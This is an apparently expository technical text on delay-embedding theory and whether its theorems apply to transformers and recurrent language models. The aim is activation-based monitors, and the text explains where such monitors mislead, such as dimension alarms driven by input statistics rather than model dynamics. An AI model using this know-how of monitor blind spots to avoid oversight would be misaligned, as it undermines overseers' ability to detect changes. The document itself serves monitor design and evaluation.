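Periodic driving is the most common kind in laboratories, and it can violate the condition on the driver's cycles. Suppose a pendulum swings in step with its motor, and an instrument measures its displacement exactly once per motor period. Every reading is then the same. The pendulum passes most positions twice per cycle, once in each direction, so two different phases of the motor give the same constant list of readings, no matter how many delays are used.

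Sampling at a simple fraction of the driving period causes similar trouble. With four readings per period, each run cycles through the same four phases of the driver. Stark's condition rules this out by requiring that qτ is not a whole number for any q from 1 to D − 1, where τ is the sampling interval measured in driving periods. The theorem for this case also needs D ≥ 2m + 3. With m = 3 and D = 9, twelve readings per period meet both requirements, but four readings violate Stark's condition because qτ = 1 when q = 4.

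An experimenter who always samples at the same phase can ignore the problem, because there is only one phase to reconstruct. With four readings per period, seven delays recover both the three-variable state and which of the four phases it belongs to. In text, the same problem would occur if the delay equaled the length of a repeating phrase, since every entry of the delay vector would come from the same place in the phrase.

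### Random inputs and one map per symbol

Random input fits the same scheme if we treat the entire sequence of inputs as the driver's state and a shift of one place along it as the driver's rule. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and colleagues, 2003) proves embedding theorems for arbitrary and random driving, with iterated function systems as a special case. The space of sequences has infinite dimension, which Shalizi regrets in *State-Space Reconstruction*. With n infinite, the count 2(m + n) + 1 is also infinite, so this approach gives no finite number of delays for recovering the state and the whole input sequence together.

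The known-driver version of the theorem still holds. Richter and Schreiber restate it in *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*. If D ≥ 2m + 1 and f and h are generic, the map from the state to the delay vector is an embedding for almost every input sequence. They stress that the readings alone are not enough, however many delays one uses, because the map also depends on the inputs.

"Almost every" means that a sequence drawn at random gives an embedding with probability 1. For a finite alphabet, this means that every string that can occur gives an embedding, because D successive readings involve only D − 1 inputs and every possible string of D − 1 symbols has a positive probability. *Iterated Function System Models of Digital Channels* (Broomhead, Huke and colleagues, 2004) states the theorem for this case without the "almost": for a generic set of maps and a generic observable, every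 string of D − 1 symbols gives an embedding.

Inputs that vary continuously can include exceptions, like the half-turns in Stark's example. Inputs close to an exceptional one give embeddings in principle, but distant states then have nearly identical delay vectors, so a little measurement error is enough to mistake one for the other.

The delay map changes with the inputs, and the reason is easiest to see when the observable is the state itself. *Learning iterated function systems from time series of partial observations* (Gibson and Lamb, 2025) uses a system that picks one of three maps at random at each step: 3x(1 − x), 3.5x(1 − x) or 4x(1 − x). From x = 0.5, the next value is 0.75, 0.875 or 1. A plot of each value against the one before it therefore shows three arches, one for each map. The delay vectors (0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, 1) start from the same state and differ only because the inputs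 differ.

An alphabet of K symbols gives up to K^(D−1) delay maps, each of which produces its own copy of the state space. These copies can cross. All three arches start at the origin, because all three maps send 0 to 0, so the delay vector (0, 0) could have come from any of them. Broomhead and colleagues show that such crossings can persist under small changes to the maps. Crossings are harmless if the inputs are already known, but they prevent the inputs from being recovered from the delay vectors alone.

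A monitor can use the distance between two delay vectors to measure a difference between states only if the model received the same inputs during both windows. With GPT-2's vocabulary and D = 7, there are about 1.6 × 10^28 possible strings of six tokens, each with its own delay map. A plot that pools delay vectors from a whole text combines points from many of these maps, usually with only one point from each.

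### When nobody has recorded the inputs

Sometimes the signal itself reveals the inputs. Richter and Schreiber simulated a damped oscillator with a natural period of about 7.3 time units and gave it kicks of random strength. When the kicks came one to three periods apart, the delay plot showed a clear two-dimensional structure, even though it was made without using the times or strengths of the kicks. When the gaps ranged from zero to half a period, the plot showed no clear structure. A normal heartbeat resembles the well-spaced case, because the heart's electrical signal returns to a resting level between beats and the timing of the beats can be measured afterwards. A language model, however, receives a token at every step and has no resting interval.

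Noise that displaces the whole state at every step is harder still to handle. In *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise*, Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues (1998) consider systems in which the next state is a fixed function of the present one plus an independent random displacement. Their theorem requires several measurements at each step. Counting the unknowns suggests why. With m = 3, nine successive states depend on 27 unknown numbers, three for the starting state and three for each of the eight displacements, while a single observable supplies only nine readings. The requirement can be met in open models, where an engineer can record as many activations per token as storage allows, but it means giving up on following the model through a single number.

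Gibson and Lamb go furthest in removing the need for a record of the inputs. They assume that a Markov chain selects the map at each step from a finite set of smooth, invertible maps. Their method first sorts the delay vectors into separate copies of the state space. It then uses the order in which the trajectory visits these copies to identify which map acted at each step, and finally fits a model with one function per map. Given unlimited data, the fitted model is equivalent to the original system up to a smooth change of coordinates.

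Gibson and Lamb's demonstrations are small. Both use two-dimensional state spaces, one with two maps and the other with three. With D = 3, the method had to separate 4 copies in the first and 9 in the second. They found D by raising it until the copies separated, and they leave open how to choose it for high-dimensional systems. Sorting 10^28 copies is infeasible, but a language model's operator doesn't need to, because the software already logs every token. The operator would only have to do the last stage, fitting the maps. The fitted model would have to share parameters across tokens, since most tokens are too rare to provide enough data for separate maps. Gibson and Lamb also assume that the chain selects maps without regard to the state, which is false when a model writes its own text.

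### Checking a language model against the conditions

Stark's theorems require a compact state space of fixed, nonzero dimension. An ordinary transformer has no such space while its context grows, because every token enlarges the cache. If the context window is bounded, the states form a finite set of strings, which has dimension zero, so the theorems still don't apply.

Applying the known-driver theorem to transformers has a more basic problem. The theorem is about distinguishing states that started out different but receive the same inputs. The text alone determines a transformer's state, so once the whole text is known, only one state is possible and there is nothing to distinguish.

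Recurrent models come closer because they carry a vector of fixed size, which in many designs stays within a bounded region. Strictly, each token's map must carry M onto all of M, but a model that gradually forgets shrinks the region. Placing the region inside a closed space, such as a sphere, and extending the maps over the rest of that space can usually solve this problem.

The number of delays is a bigger obstacle, because a memory of 10,000 numbers would require 20,001 delays, more than most answers have tokens. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli base the required number on the dimension of the attractor, but Stark's theorems and the version for iterated function systems base it on the dimension of M. To use a short delay vector, a designer would first have to show that the memory collapses onto a low-dimensional surface, as the transistor's state does.

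**A smooth, invertible map for each token.** Appending a token to a growing cache loses no information, but the result lies in a larger space, so this isn't a map from M to itself. A bounded window drops its oldest token, so its map isn't invertible. With a three-token window, for example, 001 and 101 both become 011 when the next token is 1.

A simple recurrent model might multiply each component of its memory by a factor a and add an amount b, both set by the token. In exact arithmetic, one can undo this step as long as a is not zero, but on a computer, rounding can make this impossible. If a = 0.01, a difference of 1 between two memories shrinks to 10^−10 after five tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, that is too small to register next to a value near 1, so the two states become effectively identical.

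Takens proved a version of his theorem for maps that merge states. Cliff and colleagues explain that the delay vector then determines the state at the end of the window but not at the start. That would suit a monitor, which needs the current state, but this version covers only autonomous systems. Cliff and colleagues conjecture that the theorems for driven systems extend in the same way, and they cite encouraging experiments but no proof.

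**An observable that depends only on the system.** In most architectures, a hidden state depends directly on the current token, because the layers add their outputs to that token's embedding. A probe on the hidden state of a recurrent model therefore measures the memory and the token together. In the extreme case, its output depends only on the token, and the delay vectors just re-encode the text.

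Adding the current token to the state doesn't solve this, because the next step replaces that token. Two states that differ only in their current token then merge, and the map is no longer invertible. An observable taken from the recurrent memory is a better choice. A designer can test any observable by collecting its readings at every occurrence of one common token, such as "the", and measuring how much they vary. If they hardly vary, the observable carries little information about the context.

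**The system must not influence its driver.** A fixed text meets this condition, but free generation does not, because the activations influence the next token and the driver's rule R must then depend on x as well. Stark thought a similar theorem probably holds for systems that influence each other, but left it to a later paper. His conjecture is about smooth rules on manifolds, so even a proof would not cover the choice of a token.

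The failure matters less if the software logs the tokens. The theorem for iterated function systems guarantees an embedding for every string of symbols, however the string was produced. So for a recurrent model that meets the other conditions, the delay vector and the logged tokens together determine the memory at the start of the window, even if the model chose those tokens itself.

A Lyapunov exponent computed along the logged tokens, however, measures only how a small disturbance grows if the text stays the same. In free generation, the disturbance may also change the text, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs can then separate much faster.

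### Random draws as the driver

If the sampler's random draws are treated as the driver, the system is a skew product again, because the activations do not influence the draws. But the theorems also require the map from one state to the next to be smooth and invertible for fixed draws, and token selection is neither smooth nor invertible.

Consider a recurrent model with two tokens, whose memory is a single number x between 0 and 1. Token A sends x to 0.5x + 0.3, and token B sends x to 0.5x. Both maps are smooth and invertible. Suppose the draws at one step make the sampler choose A when x is below 0.6 and B otherwise. The combined map is discontinuous at 0.6, sending 0.59 to 0.595 but 0.61 to 0.305. It is also not invertible, because 0.2 and 0.8 both go to 0.4.

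Small changes cannot remove such tears. If the states form one connected region and the logits vary continuously across it, any draws that give two states different tokens must produce a boundary between them. Other draws move the boundary. Over a window of D readings, the boundaries cut the state space into pieces, one for each string of tokens that the draws allow. The delay map on each piece is the ordinary one for that string, but no theorem described here prevents the images of different pieces from overlapping. Telling the pieces apart requires the token log.

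Soft Thinking removes the jump because it feeds back an average instead of choosing a token. Takens's original theorem becomes relevant when the prompt is fixed and only a single vector is fed back. For the 896-component loop in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the count based on manifold dimension is 1,793 delays, though a low-dimensional attractor would need far fewer. The theorem also requires the loop to be invertible, which a neural network's design does not guarantee. If the loop isn't invertible, Takens's later version still recovers the state at the end of the window.

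### Which settings a theorem covers

| Setting | Closest theorem | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer reading a fixed text, growing context | Known driver | No. The state keeps growing, and the full text allows only one state |
| Transformer generating, growing context | None | No. Under sampling, the tokens also depend on the state |
| Transformer with a bounded window | None | No. The states are finitely many strings |
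| Recurrent model, tokens logged | Iterated function systems, 2m + 1 delays | Yes, if the updates are smooth and invertible and the observable reads only the memory |
| Recurrent model sampling, only the draws logged | Random driving | No. The choice of token makes the map discontinuous |
| Continuous feedback, fixed prompt and one vector | Takens | Yes, if the loop is smooth and invertible; otherwise only for the state at the end of the window |

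Even a "yes" in the table holds only for generic maps and observables, and a trained model is one particular case.

Most deployed language models are transformers with growing contexts, so no embedding theorem applies to monitors built on these models, including navi-SAD. Navi-SAD's delay vectors may still preserve useful information about the model's state, but showing this requires comparing them with saved activations among windows that share the same recent tokens.

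## Separating the input's structure from the model's

A system that is not itself chaotic can trace a fractal in delay space when it is driven by a sequence of symbols. Chaotic attractors are often fractal too, so a fractal alone does not show that a driven system is chaotic. The dimension of a fractal produced this way depends on the symbols as well as on the system, so a monitor that tracks dimension may be measuring changes in the text rather than in the model.

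### How symbols draw a fractal

Broomhead and colleagues model digital channels, such as a wire that carries a message as pulses. Each symbol of the message changes the channel's state through its own map. They assume that every map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together. If a sender repeats one symbol, the channel settles to a fixed state, whatever state it started in. A random message keeps switching between maps, and the state settles onto a set A that satisfies

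A = w₁(A) ∪ w₂(A) ∪ … ∪ w_K(A)

where w_k is the map for symbol k. A therefore consists of K shrunken copies of itself, each of which consists of K smaller copies, and so on. The copy that contains the current state corresponds to the last symbol, the smaller copy inside it to the symbol before that, and so on back in time. This list of symbols is the point's address, and it is the input history with the newest symbol first. If the copies overlap, one point can have several addresses.

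In one example, each pulse pushes a damped oscillator one way or the other. The attractor has two pieces, one on each side of a straight line, so a receiver can identify the last pulse by which side the state is on. If the pulses come too fast, the oscillator has less time to settle between them, and the pieces begin to overlap.

A system with a single variable is enough to see how this works:

x(t + 1) = x(t)/3 + b(t + 1)

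Here b is 0 when the next symbol is A and 2/3 when it is B. Starting from x = 0, the message B, A, B gives 0.667, 0.222 and 0.741. The last value lies in the top third of the interval from 0 to 1, so the last symbol was B. Subtracting 2/3 and multiplying by 3 gives back 0.222, which lies in the bottom third, so the symbol before it was A. No value falls in the middle third, or in the middle third of any remaining piece. The attractor is the middle-thirds set from Sauer's illustration.

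If two copies of the system start in different states and receive the same message, the distance between them shrinks to a third of its previous value at every step. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10, so the system is not chaotic.

The correlation dimension follows from counting pairs. Two states that share their last n symbols lie within 3^(−n) of each other, and two states that differ in one of those symbols lie at least that far apart. If the symbols are independent and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, two randomly chosen moments share their last n symbols with probability (p₁² + p₂²)^n. The correlation integral at distance 3^(−n) has this value, so

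correlation dimension = ln(p₁² + p₂²) / ln(1/3)

The dimension is 0.63 when the input probabilities are equal. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.18, even though the system stays the same.

Estimating the Lyapunov exponent from the series alone, by finding two similar values and following what comes after each, can give the wrong sign. Two states that share their last five symbols are at most 0.004 apart. If their next symbols differ, the states that follow are at least a third apart, about 80 times farther. The different inputs cause this separation, but in the series it looks like divergence produced by the system's own dynamics.

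### What a dimension alarm responds to

The formula is easier to interpret as a ratio:

correlation dimension = −ln(p₁² + p₂²) / |λ|

The numerator is a form of entropy that measures how varied the message is, and the denominator is the rate at which the system loses information about its past. A change in either can change the measured ratio.

| Shrink factor per step | Symbol probabilities | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
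|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.10 | 0.63 |
| 1/3 | 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.18 |
| 1/46 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −3.83 | 0.18 |

An alarm set to fire when the dimension drops below 0.4 will fire if the message becomes mostly A's, even though the system hasn't changed. It will also fire if the message stays balanced and the system starts forgetting much faster. The operator can't tell from the reading which of these happened. If the system's factor changes from 1/3 to 1/46 just as the message changes from lopsided to balanced, the reading stays at 0.18 and the alarm misses the change in the system.

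The box-counting dimension avoids part of this problem. It is 0.63 for both messages at a shrink factor of 1/3, because covering the attractor takes a box for every string that can occur, however rare. But a short record contains few of the rare strings, so an estimate from real data would still fall if the message became lopsided.

For ordinary text, the ratio is likely to be large. Suppose two independent continuations of a text agree on the next token 5% of the time, which corresponds to an entropy of about 3, and the effect of a disturbance on the model halves every seven tokens, so that λ is about −0.1. The ratio is then 30. When the copies overlap, this is only an upper limit on the dimension, but delay vectors with three entries cannot show a dimension above 3 anyway. With these settings, a reading clearly below 3 would need an entropy under 0.3, which means continuations that agree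 about three times in four. Repetitive text, such as a table or a loop, is therefore the first explanation to suspect for a low reading, and counting repeated phrases would detect it with less computation.

### Structure in untrained networks

A recurrent neural network that reads symbols is an iterated function system too, with one map per symbol. In the late 1980s, researchers trained such networks on the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar from psychology experiments, and found that the networks' states formed clusters matching the states of the grammar. Some of them attributed the clusters to training. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) showed that the same clusters appear without training in a two-unit network with random weights, fed every Reber string of up to eight symbols. They appear because the last two symbols determine the grammar's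 state, and contracting maps send strings with the same ending to nearby network states.

The way an observer records a system can also create structure. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen considers a point moving round a circle at constant speed. If the observer notes only whether the point is on the left or the right, the sequences from many speeds form a context-free language, the kind that nested brackets require. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the sequences form a context-sensitive language, which takes a more powerful machine to recognise, even though the motion is just as simple.

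Networks can also be chaotic without input. In the same paper, Kolen gave a three-unit network no input and ran it from a thousand starting points within 0.01 of one another. After 50 steps, the network's states had spread over the whole attractor. A complicated shape could therefore come from either the input or the network.

Clusters of states in an untrained recurrent network can, on some data, predict the next symbol almost as well as those in a trained one. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková grouped the states of 16-unit networks into up to 300 clusters and predicted the next symbol from what had usually followed each cluster. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 equals uniform guessing. On a symbol sequence derived from a chaotic laser, untrained networks scored 0.17, trained networks 0.14, and the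 best conventional model with a variable-length memory 0.20. Training helped more on an artificial language of nested strings, improving the score from 0.68 to 0.51, close to the best possible score of 0.48.

Most of what a probe or a delay plot finds in a trained network could therefore come from its architecture and input, so a random-weight copy of the model is a natural comparison. But the contraction explanation depends on small initial weights, and training can produce maps that no longer contract.

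Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the dimension formula to nonlinear networks, whose maps shrink different distances by different factors. Let H be the rate at which the number of possible strings grows with their length, which is ln 4 for four symbols in any order. If every map shrinks distances by a factor between r_min and r_max, and the copies do not overlap, then

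H / |ln r_min| ≤ dimension ≤ H / |ln r_max|

This holds for the box-counting dimension, which is why H depends on the number of possible strings and not on their frequencies. Tiňo and Hammer drove random five-unit networks with 10,000 symbols, and the measured dimensions fell between the bounds.

In many newer recurrent models, the token also sets how strongly the memory shrinks. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, give an upper bound on the dimension for this case. The bound is the number γ for which the shrink factors, each raised to the power γ, add up to 1. With two tokens that shrink distances to a half and a quarter, γ is 0.69. If a text stops using the second token, only one map remains and the dimension drops to zero.

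### Belief states in transformers

In transformers, the best-studied fractals come from text whose source is a hidden Markov model. Suppose that the source has three hidden states. A reader who knows the source but sees only its tokens can assign a probability to each state, and the three probabilities mark a point in a triangle. This point is the reader's belief state. If η_i is the probability of state i before token w arrives, then afterwards

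new η_j = Σ_i η_i T_ij(w) / Σ_i Σ_k η_i T_ik(w)

where T_ij(w) is the probability that the source moves from state i to state j and emits w. Each token has its own map, so beliefs can form a fractal for the same reason as the states of a digital channel.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a test of whether a model trained only to predict the next token represents these beliefs. The experimenters trained transformers on such a source, called Mess3, recorded hidden states at every position for all inputs, and looked for a linear projection onto the belief triangle. They found a two-dimensional projection that closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match improved as the model's prediction loss fell.

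This fractal comes from Mess3, the process that generated the text. The model learned to represent it during training because tracking beliefs about the process's hidden state lets the model predict the next token well. An observer who didn't know about Mess3 could easily mistake the fractal for a strange attractor in the model's own dynamics.

A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), found two different fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. The final layer's output matches the beliefs. The vectors just after attention, before the next computation in the layer, form another fractal that does not. Attention builds it by adding up three vectors, one for each token in the alphabet, with weights that fade with distance into the past. The two-symbol system computes a sum of the same kind:

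x(t) = b(t) + b(t − 1)/3 + b(t − 2)/9 + …

Any attention head whose weights fade in this way can produce a fractal from random symbols, so the fractal shape is weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs. The strong evidence in the 2024 experiment is that the points lay where Bayes's rule predicted. Checking this requires an exact description of the source, which nobody has for ordinary text.

### When the model embeds its input

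Several papers describe sequence models as performing delay embedding. In these papers, the model receives a series of measurements from an outside system and reconstructs that system's hidden state. A delay-embedding monitor is supposed to reconstruct the model's own state, so these results do not directly support it.

Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, trained one-layer models to predict a single noisy variable of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. They then tried to decode the two unseen variables from the activations, and checked whether each state's 20 nearest neighbours in the activations were its neighbours in the real system. The transformers' embeddings were poor at first and gradually approached the quality of the linear recurrent models' embeddings, which were better even before training. Models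 with better embeddings also tended to predict better.

For linear recurrent models, Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, explain why this happens. In the simplest case the state h is a single number, y is the input, and c is a constant:

h(k + 1) = ωh(k) + y(k) + c

The input between two successive states can be computed from them, since y(k) = h(k + 1) − ωh(k) − c. A list of successive states therefore contains all the information in the list of inputs. If the inputs embed the outside system, so do the states, for any value of ω. Ng and Kutz show that the reconstruction is numerically stable for any number of delays when ω is between −1 and 1. The two-symbol system is a model of this type with ω = 1/3.

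Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that single-layer transformers can form a delay embedding of a partly observed nonlinear system if they have enough context and large enough internal vectors. For linear systems, a single attention head without other components can only average past values, because its weights are never negative and add up to 1. Predicting a steady oscillation can require subtracting one past value from a multiple of another, which the head can't do, so it smooths the oscillation out.

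In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) give the clearest example of how a measured dimension can follow the input. They trained small two-layer transformers on a series from one system and then, without retraining, gave them series from another, the Lorenz-96 system, which can have any number of variables. They raised the number of variables from 3 to 25 and measured how many past values a simple Markov model needed to imitate the transformer's predictions. The number of past values grew in proportion to the dimension of the system behind the series, as did an effective dimension they computed from the attention weights.

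The weights were the same throughout, but anyone monitoring the effective dimension would have seen it rise by a large factor because of the series in the prompt. Under Stark's theorem for unknown drivers, an observer's delay vectors can recover the driver along with the system, so the input can raise their dimension too.

These models read binned numbers from sources with a well-defined low-dimensional state. A person typing to a chatbot has no such known state. The experiments show that attention can collect the information when the source makes this possible, but concluding that a language model embeds its user would be a stretch.

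### Accounting for the input

Leaving out the input can distort even a simple fit. Suppose the message in the two-symbol system is persistent, with each symbol repeating the previous one 90% of the time. An analyst who predicts x(t + 1) from x(t) alone gets a best-fitting coefficient of

(1/3 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.8/3) ≈ 0.89

where 0.8 is the correlation between successive symbols. By this estimate a disturbance takes about six steps to halve. If the analyst includes the next symbol in the fit, the coefficient is 1/3, and the disturbance halves in less than one step. The long memory belonged to the message. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a nonlinear method for brain recordings, warns of the same error and corrects it by including measured inputs in the model.

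The simplest correction for a delay-embedding monitor is to put the inputs into the vector:

(s(t), …, s(t − D + 1), u(t), …, u(t − D + 2))

Here u(t) is a numerical code for token t. A code with one entry for each of 50,000 tokens would make the vector far too large, so the designer needs a shorter one, such as a few components of the token embedding. Any shorter code may leave out the part of the input that matters. As a check, the designer can predict the next reading twice, once from the recent tokens alone and once from the recent tokens and past readings. If the past readings don't improve the prediction, the delay vectors add no information beyond the recent text.

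In a transformer, the whole text determines every reading, so an improvement from adding past readings means only that they carry information about older text or make the recent text easier to use.

A second approach fits the internal and input-driven parts separately. Record a vector z(t) of activations and fit

z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

by least squares. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the input enters. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, build on this idea to compare two systems. An earlier method ignored the inputs and could classify two similar systems as different because they were driven differently, which is the problem that *InputDSA* addresses.

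*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement-learning agents with recurrent memories. The method compares systems using the matrices B, AB, A²B, …, which give an input's effect immediately, one step later, two steps later, and so on. The distance between two systems splits into one term for internal dynamics and one for how the input enters. The experiments counted the agent's previous action as an input, along with its observation and reward. A language model's own output tokens would also need to be counted as inputs.

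When the model chooses its own input, the fit can fail to separate the input's effect from the model's own dynamics. Suppose b always equals half of x, so the rule x(t + 1) = x(t)/3 + b(t) reduces to x(t + 1) = 0.83x(t). A system with an internal coefficient of 0.83 and no input then fits the data just as well as one with a coefficient of 1/3 and the input. Greedy decoding creates a similar problem because the state determines each token. Random sampling helps because the same state can then produce different tokens. A single matrix A also cannot describe a model in which each token changes how fast the memory fades.

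Researchers have only begun to apply such methods to language models. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) examines whether the dynamics behind a decision differ between brains and large language models. Its method separates change caused by the input from change generated by the network, and was first validated on synthetic systems. According to the paper, for any recurrent network there is a feedforward network with the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the dynamics differ.

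An engineer with an open model can experiment on it directly instead of relying on a fit. For a recurrent model, the engineer can start two copies with different hidden states and feed them the same tokens. If the hidden states converge, the structure that remains comes from the tokens and the maps they select. For a transformer, the engineer can change one early token, keep the rest of the text fixed, and measure how long the later activations differ.

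## Building the reconstruction and counting the data it needs

Building delay vectors from a language model requires choosing the observable, the number of channels, the delay τ, the number of delays D, and which answers to analyse. The embedding theorems give little guidance on these choices because they assume an infinitely long, noise-free record. Physicists have developed rules of thumb since the 1980s, mostly for autonomous systems. Designers can still use them to spot a bad choice for a language model, but satisfying them does not make a theorem apply to a model that falls outside its assumptions.

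### Choosing what to record

The observable should be a smooth function of the state. In *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, Bradley and Kantz (2015) give an overflowing event counter as an example that breaks this condition. Some measurements of a language model have similar problems.

The simplest option is to project the hidden state onto a fixed direction, which takes one multiplication per component. A random direction is unlikely to miss any part of the hidden state completely. A direction with a known meaning, such as the assistant axis, is easier to interpret but may miss most of the changes in the hidden state. In many models, a few components are far larger than the rest and dominate a random projection, so it helps to divide each component by its standard deviation first.

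A linear probe's score is also a projection, along a direction chosen to track some property. The designer should record the score before converting it to a probability. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but the scores behind them are 6.9 and 9.2. If the monitor records probabilities, its readings can stay nearly constant over long stretches of text, and the delay vectors then cluster in one corner of the reconstruction space.

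The log-probability of the chosen token is sometimes available when the activations are not. But it depends on which token was sampled as well as on the model's state, and it stays close to zero in predictable text. The entropy of the whole next-token distribution does not depend on which token was sampled, and it varies smoothly with the final hidden state.

Attention statistics, such as navi-SAD's cosine distance, compare the newest token with everything before it, so they may carry information about earlier text that a single projection misses. But they tend to drift as the text grows, so the designer has to remove the drift before measuring distances.

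Bradley and Kantz recommend repeating the analysis with a different measured quantity, because a result that holds for both is more credible. Krakovská (2015) uses false nearest neighbours, a test described below, to choose both the measured quantity and the number of delays.

An open model also allows the designer to use several channels at once. Bradley and Kantz recall a conjecture from 1980 that any set of quantities can serve as coordinates if it labels the states uniquely and smoothly, and they are surprised that this is so rarely used. Three projections, each read at two times τ tokens apart, give a six-entry vector that spans only τ tokens, while six entries from one projection would span 5τ. The designer has to put the channels on a common scale, or the largest one will dominate the distances. Channels that duplicate each other add little but noise. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis (2008),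 in *State Space Reconstruction for Multivariate Time Series Prediction*, note that one can choose the number of coordinates by minimising the prediction error.

An engineer who can save the whole hidden state doesn't need delays to recover it. The remaining reasons to use delays are that one number per token takes little storage and that the order of the readings may be informative.

### Delay and number of delays

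If the delay τ is too small, the entries of a delay vector are nearly equal and the points lie close to a diagonal line. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and readings τ tokens apart have a correlation of 0.98. The pairs then have a standard deviation of 1.41 along the diagonal and 0.14 across it, so measurement noise of 0.1 hides most of the structure. If τ is too large, a chaotic attractor folds over on itself in the reconstruction. Theiler (1990), in *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series*, warns that uncorrelated entries inflate the estimated dimension.

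The delay τ is usually the first zero of the autocorrelation or the first minimum of the mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one reading reduces the uncertainty about another, and it captures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. Theiler advises that τ should not be much shorter than the time over which correlations fade, and that the vector's span, (D − 1)τ, should not be much longer than that time.

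Specialists disagree about whether the delay, the number of delays or the overall span matters most. Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, holds that there is in general a best overall span, but no best delay or number of delays on its own. Lai and Lerner, in *Effective scaling regime for computing the correlation dimension from chaotic time series*, found that the delay matters more than the number of delays. A designer can try several combinations instead of relying on either view. Grassberger advises against any setting at which the estimated dimension has a local minimum, because the reconstruction then misses degrees of freedom that appear at nearby settings.

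These rules come from signals sampled many times per oscillation. Tokens are much coarser samples, and if the autocorrelation is already near zero after one token, τ = 1 is the natural choice. But a probe score that follows the topic may stay correlated for hundreds of tokens, and a delay that long would span most of an answer.

A reconstruction with too few delays can place distant states next to each other. For example, the Hénon states (x, y) = (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.2) coincide when D = 1, although different readings follow them. A second delay separates them because the readings one step earlier were 0.67 and −0.67.

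The false-nearest-neighbours test looks for such cases. For each delay vector v(i), it finds the nearest other vector v(j) and computes

|s(i + 1) − s(j + 1)| / |v(i) − v(j)|

If this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, v(j) counts as a false neighbour. The designer raises D until the share of false neighbours is close to zero. *False nearest neighbors* (Schreiber, 1999) shows that two delays are enough for the Hénon map and three for the Lorenz system, but that adding 10% noise to the Hénon series makes the required number less clear.

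According to *False-nearest-neighbors algorithm and noise-corrupted time series* (1997), even a little noise can make the test give a wrong answer on a large data set, and the problem grows with the length of the series. This happens because a longer record contains closer neighbours. Once they are closer together than the noise level, the numerator of the ratio stops shrinking while the denominator continues to shrink.

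The test also assumes an autonomous series, meaning one whose next state depends only on its current state. Two nearly identical states that receive different tokens give different next readings, and the test counts them as false neighbours however large D is. The designer can include the tokens in the delay vectors or compare only moments with the same next token. The second option leaves much less data for each comparison. If "the" makes up 4% of a 2,000-token text, there are only 80 moments to compare for that token, and far fewer for most others.

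Another approach is to raise D until the estimated dimension, or another quantity of interest, stops changing. But each noisy reading enters D vectors, so raising D spreads the noise to more of them.

### One answer or many

A typical answer is too short for most of these measurements, so the designer may want to pool readings from several answers. Twenty answers of 500 tokens give 10,000 readings. Each delay vector has to come from a single answer, because a vector that spans two answers mixes unrelated states.

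Pooling assumes that all the answers move over the same set of points. If the topic shifts each answer into its own region, points from different answers are never close. Of the 50 million pairs in the pool, only the 2.5 million within single answers can then be close, and the larger distances mostly measure how the topics differ.

If several answers share a prompt and begin with the same words, their activations are identical over that stretch. The resulting pairs at distance zero stop the correlation integral from falling as r shrinks, which pushes the estimated dimension towards zero. Removing the shared openings solves this.

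A pooled dimension describes a collection of answers, so a monitor cannot use it to flag a single answer. Pooled vectors are better suited to a monitor that maps in advance where ordinary answers go and then scores each new vector against that map.

### Pairs that are close only in time

The correlation integral C(r) is supposed to count pairs of points that are close because the trajectory returned to the same region. In a slowly varying series, most close pairs are successive points on the same short piece of path. Such a piece is one-dimensional, so these pairs push the dimension estimate towards 1.

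Suppose an attractor has dimension 5 and size 1, and the record has 1,000 points, which make about 500,000 pairs. The trajectory moves 0.01 per token and is nearly straight over short stretches. Roughly 500,000 × r⁵ pairs lie within distance r because the trajectory returned to the same region, which is 5 pairs at r = 0.1 and 160 at r = 0.2. About 1,000 × r/0.01 pairs lie within r because their points are neighbours in time, which is 10,000 pairs at r = 0.1 and 20,000 at r = 0.2. Doubling r roughly doubles the total, so the estimated dimension is about 1 instead of 5.

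Theiler's remedy is an exclusion window. It drops all pairs fewer than W tokens apart:

C(r) = 2 / ((N − W)(N + 1 − W)) · Σ Θ(r − |v(i) − v(j)|), summed over pairs with j − i ≥ W

In the example, W = 50 removes 10% of all pairs, including every pair that is close only in time. The remaining counts are about 4.5 and 145, which differ by a factor of 32 and give the correct dimension of 5.

Random series can also look low-dimensional without the window. Theiler shows this for autocorrelated Gaussian noise, whose correlation integral develops a shoulder that an analyst can mistake for a real slope. Grassberger lists neglecting this problem among the most common reasons for wrong claims of small attractor dimensions.

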